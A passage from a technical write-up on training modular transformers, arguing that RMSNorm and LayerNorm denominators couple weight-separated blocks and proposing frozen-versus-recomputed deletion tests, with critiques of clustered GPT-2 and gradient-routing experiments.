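which takes about $d$ operations per token rather than $d^2$. Draw a graph of one normalization layer, with its inputs and outputs as vertices and these absolute values as edge weights. For two equal blocks whose entries all have the same size, the n-cut is about 0.5 at any width. With normally distributed entries it is about 0.39.

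One of Lange and colleagues' measures multiplies Jacobians together, averages the products over inputs, and only then takes absolute values. This can miss links in RMSNorm, because the entry that links dimensions $i$ and $j$ changes sign whenever $x_i$ or $x_j$ does, so its signed average can be close to zero even if the link is active at every token. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids this. Lange and colleagues also found that measures based on how neurons respond to inputs produced different clusters from measures based on how neurons affect outputs, so Jacobian edges don't give a unique division either.

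**Penalizing variation in length** changes the network. A term such as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{len}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E_t\left(\frac{r_t}{\bar r}-1\right)^2$$

at each normalization layer pushes every token's denominator towards the average $\bar r$. If it succeeds completely, RMSNorm divides by a constant on normal text and is linear there. Deleting a block would still change the recomputed denominator, so the researcher has to freeze the scale at $\bar r$ first.

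Keeping the length of each block constant is a stronger condition. It would stop $B$ from rescaling $A$ even if we replaced $B$'s vector with its vector from another text. It would also let us delete a block from a network with RMSNorm and preserve the denominator by increasing $\varepsilon$ by $|x_B|^2/d$. For $x_B=(5,3)$ in four dimensions, the increase is $34/4=8.5$. With $x_A=(1,1)$, the denominator after deletion is $\sqrt{0.5+8.5}=3$, the same as before.

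The drawback is that no block can shrink to zero. A block meant to hold knowledge of a rare subject would have to keep the same length on text about anything else. It could use one dimension to make up the missing length, but it would have to learn to compute the right value at each layer. Penalizing only the total length lets the block shrink to zero, provided other blocks grow to compensate.

Only changing the normalization removes the coupling for all inputs. The best design depends mainly on whether the model already exists and whether its blocks are fixed. In each case, the weight penalty has to stay on while the model adapts.

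### A test for true separation

A test should show how much of one block's influence on another runs through the weights and how much through normalization. It can combine the tools described so far:

1. Fold the gains into the reading matrices, and compute the penalty from the folded weights throughout training.
2. When the penalty stops improving, set the remaining crossing weights to zero and train further with those zeros fixed.
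3. Do the three deletion runs on text that includes the subjects of every block. Record block $A$'s activations in the intact model ($a$), after deleting $B$ with the stored denominators ($a_{\text{frozen}}$), and after deleting $B$ with recomputed ones ($a_{\text{recomputed}}$).

Two numbers then describe the result at each layer and token:

$$D_{\text{direct}}=\frac{|a_{\text{frozen}}-a|}{|a|},\qquad D_{\text{norm}}=\frac{|a_{\text{recomputed}}-a_{\text{frozen}}|}{|a|}.$$

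$D_{\text{direct}}$ measures influence through weights and shared attention heads, and $D_{\text{norm}}$ measures what normalization adds. If both are zero up to rounding, deleting $B$ doesn't affect $A$. If only $D_{\text{norm}}$ is large, the weights are already separate, so the remedy is to change the normalization rather than train longer with the penalty. If $D_{\text{direct}}$ is large, some direct connection remains, and $D_{\text{norm}}$ is hard to interpret until that connection is removed.

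A neuron in $A$ with folded weights $(1,\,1,\,0.05,\,0)$ is connected to $B$ by only one small weight, and its clusterability is $2/2.0025$, or 0.999. For $x_A=(1,1)$ and $x_B=(5,3)$, the neuron's input is $2.25/3=0.75$. Deleting $B$ with the denominator frozen changes the input to $2/3$, or 0.67, so $D_{\text{direct}}$ is 0.11. Recomputing the denominator gives $2/0.71=2.83$, so $D_{\text{norm}}$ is 2.9 and almost all of the change comes from normalization.

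Applying the test both before and after step 2 shows how much influence the small crossing weights had. A useful control deletes a random set of residual dimensions that holds the same share of the squared length as $B$, which changes the first affected denominator by the same factor as deleting $B$ does. If the penalty has produced real blocks, $D_{\text{direct}}$ should be much lower for $B$ than for the random set.

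To study $A$ without removing $B$, one can instead replace $B$'s part of the stream with its values from another text, again with frozen and recomputed denominators. This keeps $B$'s length within its normal range, so the test measures how strongly the blocks affect each other in ordinary use.

### Deletion tests so far

Golechha and colleagues tested their clustered GPT-2 Small on examples that the intact model predicted correctly, keeping one of four clusters active and setting the activations of the other three to zero. In the ordinary fine-tuned model, about 30% of examples failed whichever cluster was left on, compared with about 1% in the clustered model.

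The paper interprets this as specialization, but its appendix's explanation of the counts leaves room for doubt. For many examples, three of the clustered model's four clusters were each sufficient alone. The clusters may duplicate each other, or attention and the residual stream may determine most of the prediction, so that the clusters hardly matter. A specialized cluster should be necessary as well as sufficient. The results for an image classifier are more convincing evidence of specialization, because switching off a particular cluster destroyed the recognition of particular classes, such as trucks or deer.

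Switching off clusters in GPT-2 also changes the length of the residual vector, so the later LayerNorms scale everything else differently. The 30% and 1% therefore reflect both this rescaling and the loss of the clusters' outputs. Repeating the test with stored LayerNorm denominators would separate the two effects.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is aimed more directly at removing abilities from a network. It masks gradients during training so that chosen data update only chosen parts of the network. Golechha and colleagues describe it as a way to train experts on tasks fixed in advance, and say a user can later remove the ability to do a particular task.

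The masks control which parameters learn from which data. They don't change the forward pass, so in a model with shared normalization, the part meant for removal still contributes to every normalization denominator. If that part consists of residual dimensions, deleting them enlarges the inputs to the remaining parts. Performance on other tasks could then drop because of lost knowledge or because of the change in scale. The frozen run would show which.

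A short round of fine-tuning after the deletion can hide the change of scale. If the deleted dimensions held a steady share $s$ of the squared length, multiplying the gains of each affected norm by $\sqrt{1-s}$ restores the old inputs, and fine-tuning can easily learn this rescaling. A single gain can't correct for a share that varies from token to token. Researchers who evaluate gradient routing or similar methods should therefore report results before and after fine-tuning.

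### Links that remain without normalization

Even in a model with block-diagonal matrices and no LN, an attention head that spans two blocks couples them through its shared attention pattern. A penalty therefore has to assign each head to a single block. In a SwiGLU MLP, it also has to put each neuron's gate and up projections in the same block, because the neuron multiplies their outputs.

The output joins the blocks in any case. If $A$ contributes logits of 2 and 0 for two possible tokens, $A$ alone would give the first token a probability of 88%. If $B$ contributes 0 and 3, the summed logits are 2 and 3, and the first token's probability falls to 27% even though nothing inside $A$ has changed.

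The shared output also affects what the blocks learn, because the gradient that reaches $A$ depends on the error of the combined prediction. If $B$ already predicts a token with 99% confidence, $A$ receives almost no gradient from that token and may never learn to predict it alone. Deleting $B$ would then make the model worse at predicting that token, however well the weights are separated.

A perceptron that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 59 shows how strong this dependence can be. BIMT divided it into three parallel modules that looked separate in the connection graph and were easy to study one by one. The full network was always correct, but removing any one module cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting.

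### The missing comparison

The most direct way to measure how much normalization interferes with a penalty is to train the same transformer with the same penalty, once with normalization and once without. Golechha and colleagues didn't run this experiment, and Filan and colleagues tested no transformers. Comparing Golechha and colleagues' one-layer model with their language models can't replace the experiment, because those models differ in size, task, and which matrices the penalty covered.

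The smallest test would repeat the modular addition experiment with LayerNorm. A larger one could compare two copies of GPT-2 Small, one with LayerNorm removed and one fine-tuned on the same schedule with LayerNorm kept. Both would train with the same penalty on folded weights at several strengths, and each would need a control trained without the penalty, since removing LayerNorm raises the loss by itself. An LN-free model can also lower the penalty by rescaling individual dimensions, so the edges in both copies should be corrected for the typical size of each dimension.

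If the normalized model uses its denominators in place of the connections it loses, it should reach a given clusterability with a smaller increase in loss than the LN-free model, and its $D_{\text{norm}}$ should grow as the penalty gets stronger. If the increases in loss are similar and $D_{\text{norm}}$ stays flat, the denominators are probably a side effect that a researcher can remove after training. A large $D_{\text{norm}}$ that doesn't grow would still matter for deletion, but it wouldn't be evidence that the penalty had pushed information into the denominators.
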